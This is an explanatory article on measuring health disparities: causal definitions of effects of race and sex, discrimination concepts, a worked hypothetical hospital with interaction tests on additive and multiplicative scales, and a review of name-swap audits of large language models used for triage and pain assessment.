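# Finding Which Patients Account for a Health Disparity: Effect Heterogeneity, Interaction Tests and the Inference to Discrimination

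## Disparity, effect and discrimination: three different claims

A health disparity is a difference in health or health care between social groups, such as ethnic groups or men and women. Researchers look for disparities in death rates, waiting times and treatments, and more recently in the errors of the computer models that hospitals use to predict which patients will get worse. They usually summarize a disparity as a single average, but the difference is seldom the same for all patients. It can be large among people who arrive as emergencies and absent among those who come in for planned surgery. Statisticians can test whether a disparity is uneven and find the patients among whom it is largest. Whether these results also identify where discrimination happens depends on several claims that people often treat as one in everyday speech.

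A hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients from an ethnic minority and 4,000 from the majority in one year. Of the minority patients, 100 (10%) die in hospital, compared with 240 (6%) of the majority patients. The hospital's director wants to know how large the gap is, what causes it, whether it is similar for all patients or comes mostly from some of them, and whether anyone treated patients unfairly. The death counts largely answer the first question, but not the other three.

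### The size of the gap

In this example, ethnicity is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic for which unequal treatment is normally forbidden or suspect. In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Your rights under the Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, race, religion and sex. A *group* is one category of the attribute, so the hospital has a minority group and a majority group. A *subgroup* is a set of patients who share some other characteristic, such as an age band or a type of admission. One can compare the groups within each subgroup.

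The *disparity* is the average outcome in the minority group minus the average outcome in the majority group, with no claim about what explains it or who is to blame. Here it is 10% minus 6%, or +4 percentage points. Because the outcome is death, a positive number means that the minority fares worse. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a framework for measuring disparities, subtracts in the same order. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) uses majority minus minority, so its signs have to be reversed before its figures can be compared with those that use the order here.

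Many authors define "disparity" more narrowly. Jackson and colleagues collect some of the official definitions. The committee behind Healthy People 2020, a US programme of health goals, counts only systematic and plausibly avoidable differences that harm disadvantaged groups. The US Institute of Medicine, writing about the quality of care, excludes differences that come from clinical need or patients' preferences. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) goes further and defines a disparity as a causal effect that includes a bias. On that definition, the director could not say that the hospital had a disparity until someone had worked out what caused the extra deaths and judged whether bias was involved.

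People who disagree about causes can still agree on the plain difference. But a plain difference of zero does not rule out harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that if the minority group is younger, its youth can mask the harm that its members suffer from disadvantaged neighbourhoods with few pharmacies or places to buy healthy food.

### What the word "effect" adds

Asking what causes the gap means asking what would have happened otherwise. The standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) begins with a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused the death if the patient would have been alive on that day without it. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the transplant and one without, and only one of them happens.

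The usual notation puts the condition in a subscript. Let $Y$ be the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, and let $X$ be the protected attribute, with 1 for minority and 0 for majority. Then $Y_1$ is the outcome that a patient would have as a member of the minority, and $Y_0$ the outcome that the same patient would have as a member of the majority. The effect for that one patient is $Y_1 - Y_0$. Nobody can observe both terms, so researchers estimate averages over many patients, and even those only under assumptions. (With a transplant it is fairly clear what the alternative would have been. With ethnicity it is much less so, and Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, describes a live dispute over what should stay fixed in the comparison.)

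Write $E[Y \mid X=1]$ for the average outcome among minority patients. The disparity then splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 \mid X=1] - E[Y_0 \mid X=1]}_{\text{effect among minority patients}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid X=1] - E[Y_0 \mid X=0]}_{\text{confounded part}}$$

The equation only adds and subtracts one quantity, $E[Y_0 \mid X=1]$, the death rate that minority patients would have had as members of the majority. The effect compares the same minority patients under two conditions, while the confounded part compares them with majority patients under the majority condition. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, calls the left-hand side the total variation and stresses that it contains both. The director cannot find $E[Y_0 \mid X=1]$ in any hospital record.

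### A causal diagram

To estimate it, someone has to say which variables matter and how they are connected. A common template is the standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, set out. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues fill it in for patients in intensive care, and their version suits the invented hospital as well. It has three routes between ethnicity and death:

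- **confounded:** race or ethnicity ↔ age, sex, income of the home area → death
- **indirect:** race or ethnicity → chronic illness, severity, diagnosis → death
- **direct:** race or ethnicity → death

Age, sex and area income are *confounders*. They are associated with ethnicity in the data but not caused by it, and they affect the risk of dying, partly through chronic illness and severity. The two-headed arrow marks an association without specifying a causal direction. Chronic illness, severity and diagnosis are *mediators*. Ethnicity affects them, for instance through worse access to a family doctor, and they affect survival. The *indirect effect* is the part of ethnicity's effect that passes through the measured mediators, and the *direct effect* is the rest.

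The analyst has to judge where each variable belongs in the diagram. For example, if past discrimination has shaped where minority families live and what they earn, then area income is at least partly a mediator, and some of what the diagram shows as confounding is an effect of ethnicity. A "direct" effect is only one that does not run through anything the analyst measured. If the hospital did not record how sick people were on arrival, the direct effect would include the effects of any differences in sickness that ethnicity brings about, and readers might mistake these for the effects of staff conduct.

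The diagram also shows why a "risk-adjusted" gap measures something different from the raw gap. If the director compares only patients of the same age, sex, area income, severity, illness and diagnosis, the comparison removes the indirect effect along with the confounding. That is reasonable for judging what happens on the wards, but not for judging ethnicity's overall effect on survival, since most of that effect may come from patients arriving sicker.

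### One gap, three hospitals

The totals of 10% and 6% fit very different situations. The table shows three, assuming age is the only confounder. Each pair lists the minority group's figure first.

| What lies behind the gap | Share aged 65 or over | Deaths under 65 | Deaths at 65 or over | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different ages | 75% / 25% | 4% / 4% | 12% / 12% | +4 points |
| Extra risk at every age | 50% / 50% | 6% / 2% | 14% / 10% | +4 points |
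| Extra risk in older patients only | 50% / 50% | 2% / 2% | 18% / 10% | +4 points |

If confounding by age accounts for the whole 4-point difference in death rates, there is a disparity but no effect of group membership. Minority patients die more often because more of them are old, and 10% of them would still have died if they had been members of the majority.

When minority patients face extra risk at every age, there is an effect, and it is 4 percentage points among both younger and older patients. On this scale there is no *effect heterogeneity*, which is variation in the size or direction of an effect across subgroups. Epidemiologists also call it effect modification. A claim about heterogeneity has to name the scale, because the same effect is uneven when measured as a ratio. Younger minority patients die three times as often as younger majority patients, while older minority patients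 die 1.4 times as often as older majority patients.

When the extra risk falls only on older patients, the effect is 8 points in one subgroup and zero in the other. Two explanations fit this finding equally well. Minority neighbourhoods may have few clinics, so that older residents reach the hospital with advanced heart failure, and the staff then treat equally sick patients alike. Alternatively, older patients of both groups may arrive equally sick, and doctors may delay moving the minority patients to intensive care because of their ethnicity. Both explanations would produce the same row in the table, but the hospital's doctors have discriminated only in the second case.

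Data on more patients would not help to choose between the explanations. Plečko and Bareinboim make the general point that statistical measures of a gap cannot by themselves separate the mechanisms that produce it, even with unlimited data. Different data, such as how sick patients were on arrival and when doctors referred them, might help if combined with assumptions about how those things are connected.

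Discrimination can also occur without a disparity in death rates or an effect on them. If nurses gave minority patients less pain relief because of their ethnicity, that would be discrimination even if it caused no deaths and the two groups' death rates were identical.

### What counts as discrimination

*Discrimination*, in the sense that matters most here, is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a similar but generic definition, in which something disadvantages a person because of a trait they have. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. The words "because of" in all three definitions make discrimination a claim about reasons or causes, which a difference in death rates does not settle.

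In a wider sense, a neutral rule can discriminate through its results. If the hospital gives early beds to patients who bring a letter from a family doctor, and minority patients are less likely to have one, the rule puts them at a disadvantage even though nobody looks at ethnicity. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) includes such rules in its social-science definition of discrimination when the factor they rely on lacks an adequate justification. The nearest idea in American law is disparate impact, which is distinct from disparate treatment, where an individual is treated less favourably because of race.

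The scope of discrimination law can change quickly without any change in the statistics of a gap. In July 2026, for example, the US health department announced a rule ending liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations, which cover programmes that receive federal money (HHS, 2026).

In the clinic example, the hospital's staff did nothing wrong, but other people may have, years earlier, when they decided where clinics would go or who could buy a house near one. Ruling out discrimination by the hospital therefore doesn't rule out discrimination elsewhere. The National Research Council wants social scientists to study harms that build up across domains in this way, even where the law has no means of assigning blame.

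### How far chance could account for it

The hospital's 340 deaths partly reflect chance, and another year with the same underlying risks would give a somewhat different number. Three ideas deal with this variation, and people often misread all of them. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the tested hypothesis (usually "no difference") as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. It is not the probability that chance produced the gap.

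A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of valid uses. The interval for the hospital's gap is about 2 to 6 points. With a tenth as many patients and the same death rates, it would be about −2 to +10 points, which is compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. In the smaller hospital, a test would have at most about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, so failing to detect a gap there would be weak evidence that none exists.

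### Disparities in care and disparities in predictions

Everything so far concerns a *clinical disparity*, which is a disparity in people's health or in the care they get. An *algorithmic disparity* is one in a model's predictions or errors. For example, the hospital might also run a model that estimates each arriving patient's risk of death. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) adds the prediction, $\hat{Y}$, to its version of the causal diagram as a separate variable from the real outcome, $Y$.

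The two kinds of disparity do not always occur together. A model that predicts an average risk of 10% for the minority and 6% for the majority has a 4-point disparity in its predictions, yet it is exactly right on average. A different model might have rated as low-risk 30 of the 100 minority patients who died (30%) and 48 of the 240 majority patients who died (20%). This disparity of +10 points in missed deaths could exist in a hospital where both groups died at the same rate. It can also lead to a clinical disparity if doctors rely on the low scores to decide who can wait for a bed.

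### Acting on an average

A director who knows only that the gap is 4 points will probably pay for a programme that covers everyone. If the extra risk falls only on older patients, the younger half of the minority patients have no excess risk for the programme to remove, and the older half have twice the excess that the director planned for. If the gap exists because the two groups differ in age, retraining staff to treat them alike will not close it, because the staff already do so.

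An average effect of zero can be more misleading, since people are less likely to check for effects in subgroups. Hernán and Robins construct a family of 20 in which half would die if everyone received a heart transplant and half would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. The transplant raises the risk of death from 40% to 60% among the ten women and lowers it from 60% to 40% among the ten men. Exact cancellation is probably rare, as they note, but partial cancellation is enough to make a serious harm look minor.

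The director also cannot find the problem by looking at the patients who die most often. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes that a treatment need not have a different effect in a high-risk group, and the same is true of ethnicity. In the hospital where ages differ, patients aged 65 or over die three times as often as younger ones, but minority and majority patients in that older group die at the same rate.

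## What the effect of race or sex can mean

An analyst has to define an effect before looking for the subgroups in which it is largest. To define an effect of ethnicity, the analyst has to say what "the same patient" would be like as a member of the other group.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman from the ethnic minority arrives at the invented hospital with heart failure. She lives in a district with few clinics and has no family doctor, so her illness is already advanced. A triage nurse gives her a middling urgency score, a doctor decides against moving her to intensive care, and she dies. Researchers disagree about what would have been different if she had belonged to the majority: only the face and surname the doctor saw, or also where she lived, whether she had a family doctor and how ill she was when she arrived. Their answers determine which variables an analyst may hold fixed and which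 subgroups it makes sense to compare.

### Whether race can be a cause at all

The statistician Paul Holland took the strictest view, arguing in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He and Donald Rubin summarized this as "no causation without manipulation." Nobody can assign ethnicity to a patient, so on this view ethnicity has no effect that could vary between patients. The best argument for the rule is that imagining an experiment forces people to say what would change. "She would have lived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care" specifies the change, while "she would have lived if she had been White" leaves it unclear.

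In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland still gave race a role, as a characteristic that can identify people for whom something else has a larger or smaller effect. The director could test whether a new rule for intensive-care admission saves more lives among minority patients than among majority patients. In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023), Enouen, Sun and Liu similarly propose randomized experiments on computer decisions, and then estimate how a decision's effect varies with people's characteristics, including protected ones.

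The main problem with Holland's rule is that it rules out the question many people want answered. Definitions of discrimination use the words "because of" race, so a court can't reply that race never causes anything.

### What the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, kept the requirement that a treatment be something an experimenter could manipulate, but changed the treatment from the characteristic itself to someone's perception of it. An experimenter cannot change a patient's ethnicity but can change what a doctor believes about it, for example by putting a different name on the file. The effect of interest is then the effect of perceived ethnicity on one person's decision. It begins when that person first perceives the patient's ethnicity, so the analyst may hold fixed anything already settled by then, such as the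 patient's age, her district and how ill she was on arrival.

This comes close to what most people mean by discrimination, which is much of its appeal. But the analyst has to choose whose perception counts. If the director is studying the intensive-care doctor, who first meets patients after triage, the nurse's score was set before the doctor perceived the patient, so it is fine to compare patients with equal scores. If the director is studying the whole hospital, the nurse may have scored the woman lower because of her ethnicity, and comparing patients with equal scores would then hide some of the effect.

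The most serious objection is that the approach leaves out everything that happened before the woman reached the hospital. Decades of housing discrimination could have made her far sicker, and the effect of perceived ethnicity inside the hospital could still be zero.

### Parts of race, and the gap that would remain

A name on a file can also suggest social class, religion or the language someone speaks. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Sen and Wasow (2016) extend this point by treating race as a composite of parts, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change. A researcher can vary one part in an experiment or compare people within one group who differ in that part. The director might compare minority patients who need an interpreter with minority patients who do not. A difference between them would at least point to something the hospital can fix. However, the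 effects of the parts may not add up to the effect of race as a whole. A dialect might matter only for patients from a poor neighbourhood, for example. There is also no agreed list of the parts.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, ask how much of a disparity would remain if some other factor, such as income, were distributed the same way in both groups. This question doesn't require a hypothetical change to race or any part of it. Jackson and VanderWeele (2018), in *Decomposition Analysis to Identify Intervention Targets for Reducing Disparities*, use this approach to choose which factors to intervene on.

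For example, suppose that 40% of the hospital's minority patients have no family doctor, compared with 10% of its majority patients. Among minority patients, 16% of those without a family doctor die and 6% of those with one, which gives the overall rate of 10%. Write $M$ for access to a family doctor and $Y_m$ for the outcome a patient would have with access set to $m$. As before, $X$ is 1 for minority patients and 0 for majority patients. The remaining gap is

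$$\sum_m E[Y_m \mid X=1]\,P(M=m \mid X=0) \;-\; E[Y \mid X=0].$$

If minority patients were as likely as majority patients to have a family doctor, their death rate would be 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 16% = 7%. The majority's rate is 6%, so the disparity would shrink from 4 points to 1. This assumes that the whole difference between 16% and 6% is caused by not having a family doctor. If patients without one are also older or poorer, the analyst has to account for that first.

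Nobody has to imagine the woman with a different ethnicity here, which makes this the most useful approach for someone planning a programme. It doesn't say whether anyone discriminated, though. It also requires a value judgement about which differences between the groups are acceptable. Most people would compare patients of the same age, since it isn't unfair that older people die more often. Jackson and colleagues, in their Target Study framework, call such variables "allowable". Income is more contentious. An analyst who compares only patients with equal incomes has decided that deaths due to poverty are not part of the disparity, and one who leaves income out has decided that they are. Both can do the arithmetic correctly. (Adjusting for a variable that carries part of the discrimination one is looking for is called included-variable bias.)

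### The constructivist objection

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that most counterfactual accounts of discrimination rest on a mistake about what race is. In her view, a racial category is made up of social facts, such as how institutions treat its members and what other people expect of them. Skin colour and surnames matter only because of those facts. An analyst who compares people "alike in everything but race" has therefore held fixed many of the social facts that make up race.

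*What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a parallel argument about causal diagrams. If a social feature is part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, an arrow from sex to that feature does not represent a cause. Similarly, being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, not a result of it.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of long lists of adjustment variables, but it seems weaker as an objection to measuring anything at all. Someone who believes that race consists of social meanings can still change the name on a file and see whether the doctor's decision changes. Kohler-Hausmann would reply that the experiment does not settle whether the difference is discrimination, because that takes a moral judgement about the category and how people should treat its members. That seems right, but the experiment still measures the effect of the name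 on the decision.

In their causal diagrams, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, connect group membership to patients' characteristics and outcomes with two-headed arrows. These stand for an unmeasured factor that is distributed differently across groups, so group membership is not drawn as a direct cause of either. The standard fairness model instead has one-headed arrows from race to illness and death. With two-headed arrows, the researchers can still distinguish groups that differ in their characteristics from groups in which patients with the same characteristics have different risks. An analyst can therefore test whether a disparity is uneven across patients without deciding whether race is a cause, as long as the result is not then called an effect of race.

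For the woman with heart failure, the approaches lead to different comparisons:

| Meaning of the effect | What the analyst may hold fixed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Race has no effect, but a new admission rule can | Anything settled before the rule applies | Old and new rule, separately in each group |
| Ethnicity as the intensive-care doctor perceives it | Anything settled before the doctor meets the patient, including severity and the nurse's score | Minority and majority patients who arrived equally ill |
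| One part of the bundle, such as needing an interpreter | The other parts, as far as possible | Minority patients who do and do not need one |
| The gap left after equalizing access to a family doctor | Age and other allowable differences, but not severity | Minority and majority patients of the same age |
| No effect separable from social position | Nothing that makes up the category | The groups as they are |

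Patients who arrive with advanced heart failure are a sensible subgroup for studying how doctors react to a patient's ethnicity, but a poor one for studying access to family doctors. With better access, some of the minority patients would have arrived earlier and less ill, so they would not be in the subgroup.

### Changing only the identity in a case description

The perceived-identity approach is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can control everything the decision-maker sees. Researchers have sent employers the same CV under different names, and a well-known 1999 experiment varied the race and sex of actors playing heart patients. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, which some hospitals are trying out for triage.

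Nobody can observe one patient's outcome under two identities, but an experimenter can have one of these models assess the same case under each identity without the first assessment affecting the second. But a model can also give different answers to exactly the same text, so some differences between answers have nothing to do with identity.

The largest study of this kind is Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed in characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexuality. The models produced over 1.7 million answers, which differed substantially with these characteristics. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive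 procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They were more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* instead reports that they did so six to seven times more often than was "clinically indicated". Only the comparison with other groups would measure an effect of the label. These results are averages over a thousand cases, so they do not show whether the labels mattered more for some complaints than for others.

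Two studies from autumn 2026 found very little effect on average. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra), changing only the applicant's or patient's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the triage test was not very sensitive, and could have missed a shift of up to about 0.23 places when models ranked four patients.

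Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected 58,080 answers from 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They mainly used 50 pain cases written by a clinician. They gave each patient eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stated outright or suggested by a name, and compared the answers for a White man with those for the other seven. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the study-wide correction. Six differences remained significant after a correction within a single model setup, and all six favoured Black patients. On the 50 cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is clinically trivial. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since the data could not exclude differences of about 16 percentage points in how often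 models offered them.

This is good evidence against a large average bias in rated pain on short, tidy cases. It is weaker evidence against effect heterogeneity, because the main estimates average over all 50 cases, which covered acute and chronic pain, with and without cancer, and pain after surgery. If a model rated Black patients' pain lower after surgery and higher in cancer, the average difference could still be close to zero.

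A pilot for the same study also shows the danger of holding the wrong thing fixed. The case descriptions at first included the patient's own pain rating, and 61% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model, repeated that number. This left almost no judgement for race or sex to influence, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

### Effects that depend on the case

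*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an earlier triage study by the same authors, did break its results down by type of case. It used emergency records from a Boston hospital to create 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4.1-Nano, Gemini-3-Flash, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super) rated each patient's urgency on a standard scale from 1 to 5. The two descriptions got different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

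Those percentages are a poor measure of bias. In another condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which should make the two descriptions in each pair identical. DeepSeek still rated 11.9% of the pairs differently, compared with 12.0% when name and gender were included. Most of the differences in its ratings could therefore be inconsistency.

The direction of the changes is more informative. With gender and name included, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 4%, a ratio of 2.15 to 1. Without gender and name, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.

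The imbalance varied by type of complaint. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Its ratio was 3.9 to 1 for neurological complaints and 1.45 to 1 for psychiatric ones, although the researchers had predicted that psychiatric cases would be among the worst. The formal tests they describe compare models, not types of complaint. But their totals imply a ratio of roughly 2 to 1 outside chest pain, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between that and 9 to 1, even for the most extreme of eight categories. Gemini's ratio was also high for chest pain, at 4.8 to 1, but only 1.34 to 1 overall, so a hospital that looked only at its average might have dismissed the problem.

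The gender effect also varied with age, but in opposite directions in two studies. In the Boston cases, Gemini's imbalance against women appeared only from the age of 45 and was greatest from 65. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found the reverse with a single set of symptoms: a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Three newer models assessed the case 30 times for each combination of age and gender. The table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency room, with women first.

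| Age | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% / 23% | 7% / 97% | 7% / 67% |
| 38 | 0% / 33% | 100% / 100% | 73% / 93% |
| 65 | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Claude's gap was 90 percentage points at age 25 and zero at the other two ages. Averaging over the three ages would give a gap of 30 points, which is not the gap at any of them.

Wong also gives a plausible explanation for the gap. For young women, the models tended to settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that is not caused by a tumour and is five to nine times as common in women. For young men, Claude usually also listed a possible tumour or other mass, and so sent them to the emergency room. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is much rarer in older women, which fits the absence of a gap at 65.

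It is less clear that this counts as unjustified treatment. The same symptoms can indicate different risks in men and women, so a doctor who ignored sex would sometimes make worse diagnoses. Wong replies that the symptoms need urgent investigation whichever diagnosis is right, because this condition can cause permanent vision loss. That argument is strong, but it rests on medical knowledge rather than the results of the swap. Wong did not compare the models with clinicians, so the experiment can't show whether the models sent too few young women to the emergency room or too many young men.

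The Boston and headache experiments both concern gender, and there is less evidence on whether the effect of a racial label depends on the case. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found, however, that differences by ethnicity, sex, income and insurance varied with the clinical task.

### What the model actually perceived

Changing a patient's name can change more than the patient's perceived race. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but the difference came almost entirely from one of the two White male names. The other patients scored on average 0.13 points higher than "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 higher than "Todd Walsh". If Young and Matthews had used only one name per group, they could have mistaken the model's response to "Greg Baker" for an effect of race.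 Vohra and Ravikiran add that names also suggest social class, which their design cannot separate from race.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them the same application under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked openly what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked the applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect identical content. Either way, such side-by-side tests do not show how a model would treat real applicants.

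Sen and Wasow's bundle helps in thinking about these problems because an experimenter can vary its other parts too. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) varied race, language, housing, insurance and several other details. In one model, the rating changed in 4.8% of cases labeled "White", 4.3% of those labeled "Black" and 3.4% of those labeled "Hispanic", with no sign that minority labels were especially disruptive. In another model, a note about unstable housing or homelessness raised the urgency in 15.6% of cases, while a note about stable housing lowered it in 18.2%. Young and Matthews describe a third triage experiment, by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

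If that pattern is general, a model could pass every test of racial labels and still treat minority patients worse on average, because more of them are homeless. Someone who studies perceived race would hold housing fixed and find no effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann would consider this a good example of what goes wrong when an analyst holds fixed part of what race consists of.

### From a model's answers to patients' care

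An identity swap starts from a finished description of the patient. In a hospital, the view that the person writing this description has of the patient may affect what they ask and record. If a nurse takes fewer notes about a minority patient's pain, a model that responds identically to identical notes will still pass on the nurse's bias.

The descriptions also lack detail. Young and Matthews point out that theirs leave out things a triage nurse would see, such as how the patient looks and breathes and whether they can walk. They also chose a balanced mix of cases, with 16.8% of patients in the most urgent category, compared with 5.9% in the hospital's records. When an effect varies by type of case, its average depends on the mix, so the average in such a sample may differ from the average at the hospital that supplied the records.

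Results may not carry over from one installation of a model to another. In the pain study, a copy of Gemma 3 running on an online service recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often overall than a compressed copy running locally, although the racial and sex differences didn't detectably change.

Finally, staff can ignore a model's advice or follow it more often for some patients than for others, and none of these experiments observed staff or patients. After the 2025 study, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* announced plans to pilot models in hospitals and measure their impact. Only such a study could show whether a 90-point gap in a model's recommendations makes any young woman wait longer for a brain scan.

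## Interaction tests and the choice of scale

In the Boston triage experiment, a model's gender gap looked wider for chest pain than for other complaints. Statisticians check whether a gap really differs between subgroups with an *interaction test*, which tests the hypothesis that the effect is the same in every subgroup. The analyst has to choose the scale on which to compare the effects, and that choice can reverse the answer.

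Suppose the director of the invented hospital breaks its 340 deaths down by age:

| Age | Majority deaths | Minority deaths | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 2 points | 2.0 |
| 65 or over | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 84 of 600 (14%) | 4 points | 1.4 |

Measured as a difference, the gap is larger among older patients. Measured as a ratio, it is larger among younger ones. Both descriptions are correct. Epidemiologists call differences in risk the *additive scale* and ratios the *multiplicative scale*. (As before, age is the only confounder, so the gaps within each age band are effects of ethnicity.)

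### Why the scales disagree

Because younger patients start from a lower risk, adding the same number of points at every age produces a larger risk ratio among them, as in the earlier example of a 4-point effect in both age bands. If belonging to the minority instead doubled the risk at every age, the difference would be 2 points among younger patients and 10 points among older ones.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the general result that when two factors both affect an outcome, their effects must interact on at least one of these scales. Age affects the risk of dying from almost everything, so any effect of ethnicity on mortality will vary with age when measured as a difference, a ratio or both. Readers therefore learn very little from the bare finding that "the gap varies by age".

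Their main example uses real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos added about 3.6 percentage points to the risk among smokers and 0.6 among non-smokers, but it multiplied the risk by 4.7 among smokers and 6.1 among non-smokers. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives an example in which the two scales agree. Among Dutch heart-attack patients, diabetes was associated with mortality 25.2 percentage points higher in those with depression and 9.8 points higher in the others. The mortality ratio was also larger in the depressed patients, at 2.16 compared with 1.73.

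Ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. In the hospital, 96% of younger minority patients survive, compared with 98% of younger majority patients, a ratio of 0.98. For older patients, the figures are 86% and 90%, a ratio of 0.96. Counting survivors therefore makes the relative gap larger among older patients.

Odds ratios avoid this problem. The odds of dying are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Cummings points out in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* that the odds ratio for an outcome is the inverse of the odds ratio for its opposite. In the hospital, the odds ratios for death are 2.04 among younger patients and 1.47 among older ones. The drawback of odds ratios is that few people have an intuitive sense of odds.

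### The product term

An analyst normally runs the test inside a regression. Let $Y$ be 1 for death, $X$ be 1 for minority patients, and $Z$ be 1 for patients aged 65 or over. On the additive scale the model is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X,Z) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 X + \alpha_2 Z + \alpha_3 XZ.$$

The last term multiplies group by subgroup, so it matters only for older minority patients. The coefficients correspond directly to the table:

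- $\alpha_0$ = 2%, the death rate of younger majority patients
- $\alpha_1$ = 2 points, the gap between the groups among younger patients
- $\alpha_2$ = 8 points, the difference between older and younger majority patients
- $\alpha_3$ = 4 − 2 = 2 points, the amount by which the gap is larger among older patients

The coefficient $\alpha_1$ is the gap where $Z$ is zero, though people often misread it as the overall gap. If the analyst had coded younger patients as 1 instead, $\alpha_1$ would be 4 points.

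A test of interaction checks whether the data are compatible with $\alpha_3 = 0$. The *Wald test* divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Here the standard error is about 1.9 points, which gives a p-value of 0.29 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +5.7 points.

The *likelihood-ratio test* fits the model with and without the product term and compares how probable the observed deaths are under each version. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If there is no interaction, it should exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples. The test is useful when there are several subgroups because it can check all their product terms together.

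For the odds scale, the analyst replaces the probability on the left with the logarithm of the odds. This is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X,Z)}{1-P(Y=1 \mid X,Z)} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 X + \gamma_2 Z + \gamma_3 XZ.$$

The odds ratio among older patients divided by the odds ratio among younger ones is $e^{\gamma_3}$ = 1.47/2.04 = 0.72. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 0.97, and both tests give a p-value of 0.32.

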